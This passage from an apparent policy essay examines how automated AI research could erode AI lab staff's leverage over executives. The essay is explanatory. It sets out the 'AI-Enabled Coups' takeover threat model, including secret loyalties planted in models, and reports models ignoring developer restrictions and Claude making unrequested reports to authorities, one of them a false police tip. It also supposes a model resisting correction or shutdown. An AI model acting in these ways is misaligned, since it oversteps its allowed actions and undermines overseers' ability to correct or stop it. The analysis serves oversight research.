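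Politics may also explain why AI companies would support moderate bills. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that in early September OpenAI was enlarging its policy team while Republicans and Democrats across the country stepped up their efforts to regulate AI. By November, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expected AI companies to face harsher treatment from Washington after the midterm elections. A company facing such pressure would have good reason to support moderate bills even if its researchers had no opinion about them.

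OpenAI's endorsement of the companion chatbot bill in the same announcement helps a little to separate these explanations. It suggests a broader political strategy, because the researchers' public complaints were mostly about catastrophic risks and the political group that Brockman funded, not children's use of chatbots. Staff could still have influenced the two auditing bills within that strategy, since safety researchers had specifically asked for independent testing.

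### Whether the rules would favour the leading labs

Critics say the leading labs are interested in regulation because it benefits them. Nair writes in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* that OpenAI is using state laws to build a national system that favours established companies.

Testing can burden small companies more than large ones. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The same bill would be 4% of a start-up's $10 million budget but 0.004% of a $10 billion budget. Large labs can also afford to send staff to the meetings where officials write the standards.

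But Nair also writes that the national rules OpenAI wants would exempt start-ups and models whose parameters anyone can download. If so, the smaller companies most likely to compete with OpenAI would avoid the compliance costs, which makes the charge much weaker. The rules would still have to specify when a growing start-up loses its exemption, and a low threshold would protect the leading companies.

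A limit on the pace of frontier development might hurt the companies that ask for it, because the leader would have to wait while followers could catch up. Leading labs would gain more from a rule that slowed everyone equally, because it would preserve their lead. *Pacing the Frontier* does not say which kind of limit its signers wanted, so it gives little evidence of whether the limit would serve their employers' interests.

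### Complaints from officials

Some people in Washington think researchers have made OpenAI a worse partner. Curi's sources described policymakers frustrated that AI companies opposed proposals at some points and supported them at others. A source close to the administration said OpenAI was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy" and blamed the researchers. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner and pointing to the voluntary accord. Both spoke anonymously, and the administration prefers light regulation, which gives it a reason to describe safety researchers as an obstacle.

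Some of the inconsistency comes from companies and their executives rather than researchers. Brockman signed an accord that promised independent auditing while Leading the Future, with help from his first $25 million, was supporting candidates who oppose restrictions on AI. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of paying "lip service" to regulation because they knew what the public wanted. OpenAI also supported state bills while asking Congress for national rules, which can be consistent if the company prefers one national law but will accept state laws until it gets one.

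Curi also reported that, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, researchers had complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal. If this is right, staff may have influenced a negotiation that mattered far more to their employer than a donation or a state bill. But Anthropic's leaders had also refused the Pentagon's terms, and it can help a negotiator to say that the company's scientists will not accept an offer. A Pentagon official could easily mistake that tactic for real opposition from staff.

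### Records that would show cause

OpenAI could settle much of the argument about its own policy with dated drafts of its positions on the Illinois and California bills. The researchers' account would be strong if the drafts showed that the policy team recommended opposing SB 813, researchers objected, and executives then changed the recommendation, citing those objections. Meeting notes would also help, especially if they recorded a fear that particular people would resign. The company should also look for bills on which its researchers and lobbyists disagreed, since staff influence is impossible to detect where both wanted the same result.

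A comparison between bills would be more convincing than any single record. If OpenAI changed its position on six of the eight bills that researchers campaigned for, but on only one of eight similar bills that they ignored, staff pressure would be a likely cause. If it changed its position on six of the eight bills in both groups, the political climate would be a better explanation.

Brockman's messages to Leading the Future between February and June would be the most useful evidence about the donation. They might show that he postponed the payment before his colleagues complained, or that he was ready to pay until they did. For *Pacing the Frontier*, the organisers could publish when each person signed. If hundreds of junior employees had signed before any executive, the executives may have joined to avoid falling out with their staff. If Amodei and Pachocki were among the first, the junior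 employees were following their leaders, and the large number of signatures is much weaker evidence of what staff would demand from a lab that disagreed with them.

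## How automated AI research changes staff power

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 warned that automated AI research could move faster than people can control. Automation could also weaken these employees' leverage over their employers. A lab gives in to its staff when losing them would do it more harm than conceding, and every job that AI takes over reduces that harm.

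### The argument that automation removes the check

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world could handle very advanced AI, set out a broad version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They ask how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Their reasoning rests on four premises:

1. People who seized power in the past needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse.
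2. AI systems will eventually do that work well enough to replace those people.
3. Whoever controls the systems can make them obey, openly or in secret.
4. Only a few organisations will have the most capable systems, and a few people in each will control access to them.

A leader could replace officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone with access to a lab's training process could also plant a secret loyalty in a model, which might pass it on to later models it helped build. Or a lab's leaders could keep a powerful new capability to themselves before anyone outside knew it existed.

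The argument should apply inside a lab first, because overruling staff is much easier than taking over a country. Today, a chief executive who wants to skip a safety test needs many people to train the model, prepare it for release and keep quiet. If AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) did most of this work, those people's refusal would delay the release very little.

Automation may also leave staff less able to warn about problems, because they learn how a system fails by working on it. Winsome Marketing quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that on good days "I can't help but think nothing I do matters", and that on days when everything breaks, they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

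Davidson and his co-authors want labs to forbid their models to help with coups, inspect the models for hidden loyalties, protect the training process from tampering, and record how insiders use the most capable systems. They also want labs to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, and governments to avoid relying on one supplier. Most of these safeguards depend on insiders to insist on them and notice when a leader breaks the rules. Staff therefore have a reason to demand these safeguards now, while labs still need their work.

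The third premise looks doubtful at present. In 2026, several labs' models ignored their developers' restrictions. A leader who cannot control AI agents takes a large risk by putting them in charge. A coup attempt might also make it easier for the AI systems to take power for themselves, because few people would be left to watch them.

### The argument that people become more valuable

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding what to do. Claude is much better at carrying out a goal than at choosing one.

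A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows why the remaining human work may matter more. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

Suppose AI does 80% of a lab's work ten times faster. The lab speeds up by a factor of only 3.6, because the 20% of the work that people still do now takes up about 71% of the time. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the speed-up above five, so the people who do the remaining work limit how fast the lab can go.

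Human review of code became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A study listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found more broadly that review absorbed the time coding agents saved.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task people can specify, because they would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He points out that many software teams still need engineers even though AI now writes nearly all their code. He welcomes the bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to oversee the AI.

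A bottleneck gives staff lasting leverage only if few people can do the work and AI cannot soon learn it. Code review probably meets neither condition, since many engineers can do it and labs are eager to automate it. Staff are more likely to keep leverage if they choose which expensive experiments to run or judge whether surprising results are real.

### Whether AI multiplies people or replaces them

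Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 units of work a month, and AI raises the total to 1,000. If the AI is useful only when a researcher directs it, each person produces ten units, and losing half the staff still halves the total. If agents produce 900 units by themselves, losing half the staff reduces it by only 5%. Staff have far more leverage in the first case, but outsiders who see only the lab's faster progress cannot tell the two apart.

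A real lab will probably have some of both. The following invented example compares a team of 100 with the ten people who remain after AI agents take over most of its work. The damage from a departure is the share of progress lost multiplied by the months until the lab recovers.

| Team (invented numbers) | One person leaves | Everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1% × 3 months = 0.03 months of progress | 100% × 12 months = 12 months |
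| Ten people with AI agents | 10% × 3 months = 0.3 months | 60% × 5 months = 3 months |

Losing one person sets the lab back about a day with the large team and nine days with the small team, where each person directs a tenth of the work. A mass resignation from the small team does three quarters less damage than one from the large team, because the agents keep working at 40% of the usual pace and the lab has to find only ten replacements.

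The ten could recover some of the lost leverage, because ten people who share an office can agree on a demand more easily than 100. To pose the same expected threat as the 100 did, they would have to be four times as likely to leave together. But management chose which ten to keep and may have avoided troublemakers. The ten are also probably very rich. The 90 who lost their jobs have no leverage.

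If AI later learns to choose research directions too, both numbers in the second row fall towards zero. The rise in dependence on a few researchers may therefore last only a year or two, while executives keep control of the machines.

### How much research AI does at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code to run finished models.

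The strong result on training runs matters because the people in charge of those runs are among the hardest to replace. But OpenAI's figure does not show how well agents decide whether to continue a run that has gone wrong.

The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it overstates the share of all research that AI can do. But it may understate how fast the agents are improving, because researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

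Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that in the late summer a human still had to help with most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. He also reported that some teams had stopped holding troubleshooting sessions for colleagues because agents now did that work. Junior staff could learn from experts in those sessions, so ending them could leave fewer people able to replace a senior researcher who leaves.

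Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* puts the agents' effort at 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human work. In June, the agents' total effort was still smaller than people's. The ratio does not mean that AI does three quarters of the research, because a day of agent effort may produce nothing useful. Help Net Security also notes that hard-to-automate tasks could take up a growing share of researchers' workloads, as Amdahl's law would predict.

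### The faster pace at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on Anthropic comes from METR, the non-profit that also investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on a broad index of ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

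METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders cannot check its reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling a lab's progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' productivity. Better models come from larger training runs as well as better methods, so she estimates that methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and the lab has no extra chips for experiments, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour:

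labour needed = (speed-up in methods)², or about 4 to 9 times as much.

The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. Because Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, AI would have to supply nearly all the extra labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Anthropic staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure. Such reports deserve caution. Some people claimed a fourfold gain in April 2026, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the real gain at about 1.55 times. METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress makes a large gain more plausible now, though the calculation depends on Cotra's assumptions.

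Staff would not necessarily lose leverage if AI made them ten times as productive. Cotra compares such a gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. If she is right, a lab would lose ten people's work when one researcher resigned, unless a colleague could direct the same agents equally well.

### Hiring, headcount and pay

Labs have not started replacing their workforces. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had 300 employees and OpenAI had 770 in late 2023. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300, nearly 18 times as many.

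The figures in between are less reliable. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart last updated in May 2026, gives about 3,000 employees, while Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* gives roughly 5,000 only weeks later. Palazzolo's number may have been out of date. Depending on which figure is used, Anthropic's hiring either sped up over the summer or nearly stopped, just as its models were becoming more useful.

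Mentat also notes that Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue passed $30 billion, more than six times as many as Anthropic had at a similar revenue. The gap is weak evidence of automation. Anthropic rents much of its computing power and sells a narrower range of products, so it would need fewer people anyway.

These totals cover all staff, so Anthropic's research teams could even be shrinking while the company grows.

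Pay has not fallen. Anthropic's average cost per employee is about $100,000 a month. But labs could pay this much without expecting to need the same people for long. Employees usually lose their unvested shares when a company dismisses them, so a lab could offer a very large four-year package to a researcher it expects to replace in 18 months.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

On November 10, the AI Futures Project greatly shortened its timelines, mainly because of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase that METR measured gives roughly the same figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI equity in 2024, had the most aggressive model of the group's forecasters, but even it had given less than a 4% chance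 of so large an effect by November.

The forecasters used several methods to estimate when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, and all of them now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
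| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only outcomes that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so they are less independent than they look. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Its earlier model had badly underestimated the effect of AI, and it could not explain why with confidence.

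Narayanan disputes this sort of extrapolation. The share of Anthropic's research tasks at the highest level of automation was still zero, and he doubts that automating tasks one by one will lead to a sudden jump. The first method in the table is more relevant to his objection than the second, because it concerns the judgement he expects people to keep providing. In the typical outcome that the full model kept, AI's judgement matched a median researcher's by September 2026. This is an inference from the model, not a test result, but if it is right, only the better half of researchers can still add much by choosing what to study.

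Even if the forecast is correct, staff could keep some leverage in 2027. The definition compares AI working alone to people working without AI, but a lab facing a walkout has to compare AI working alone to its staff and AI working together. A few excellent researchers might still make the AI much more productive after it had overtaken them. The same applies to the "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as a system that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire its human software engineers.

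### AI systems that refuse or report improper orders

If AI takes over the work of lab staff, it could perhaps also refuse orders as they can. Anthropic adopted this idea in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It asked Claude to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if the order comes from Anthropic. The company reasoned that people who grab power have usually needed many helpers, and that AI could remove this obstacle unless it refuses as those helpers might have.

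AI has some advantages over employees when it comes to refusing improper orders. It has no unvested shares and does not worry about being the first to object. If one copy of a model reliably refuses an order, the others probably will too, so nobody has to organise them. Outside evaluators can also test in advance whether a model will refuse by giving it thousands of versions of an improper order, which nobody could do with a human workforce.

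The most serious objection to relying on an AI's refusals as a check is that the person giving the order may control the AI. A chief executive could have the model retrained, or use a version that doesn't refuse. The refusals would then restrain customers and middle managers but not the people at the top. A lab could make this harder by requiring several people from different parts of the company to approve any change to how its models behave, and by sending a record of each change to an outside evaluator. The approvers would need protection from dismissal for this to work.

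Copying also has a drawback, because every copy shares the model's blind spots and any secret loyalty that someone planted during training. Among a hundred employees with different consciences, at least one may notice a problem that the rest miss. An executive might also split an improper project into small, harmless-looking tasks so that no copy sees enough to object.

Reporting is riskier than refusing because a mistaken report can harm an innocent person. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities about apparent fraud in an invented scenario after testers had told it to act boldly. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The case shows how an agent with internet access can waste investigators' time, although Claude was not trying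 to expose its employer. Under the January constitution, Claude should avoid reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, at least for now.

A model that resists improper orders might also resist proper ones. If it wrongly concluded that its developers were acting illegitimately, it could refuse to let them correct or shut it down, when stopping it might be urgent. A safer design would let the model decline to take part and alert a named group, but never let it sabotage work or block a shutdown. This design would still rely on human overseers. The group would have to be independent of the executives whose orders it reviewed, and at least one member would have to be willing to act.

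### Measurements that would show leverage falling

*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence about automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since provided three useful measures: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of them measures what Anthropic would lose if its staff left.

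The most direct measure of staff leverage would be how much a lab's research slows when people are away. Labs could compare progress during holidays with progress in ordinary weeks, or send a whole team on leave for two weeks while its agents kept working. If the team's work slowed by 80% in 2026 but by 20% in 2027, its collective leverage would have fallen sharply. A longer absence would be a better test, because in two weeks the agents might just finish work that people had planned before leaving.

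Evaluators could also count how many people at a lab can do each critical job and measure how long a replacement takes to become equally good. If fewer people could do a job and replacements took longer to get there, the lab would be more dependent on a few individuals. If both numbers fell, AI would probably be learning the job.

A simpler indicator is the share of a lab's AI research spending that goes to people. If that share shrinks while total research spending keeps growing, the lab is probably becoming less dependent on its staff. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or roughly $600,000 over a working year. List prices are higher than what OpenAI pays to run its own models, so the trend would be more informative than the level.

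Job offers would help separate the two effects in the team example. If the pay offered to the best-known researchers kept rising while the pay offered to ordinary research engineers fell, that would suggest a few people were becoming more valuable as the rest lost leverage. Anyone making this comparison would have to adjust the offers for changes in share prices.

Labs are unlikely to publish all of these figures, because they would show competitors whom to recruit and employees how much they could demand. An evaluator with the access METR had at Anthropic, which included headcount data, could collect the figures privately and report only whether they were rising or falling.
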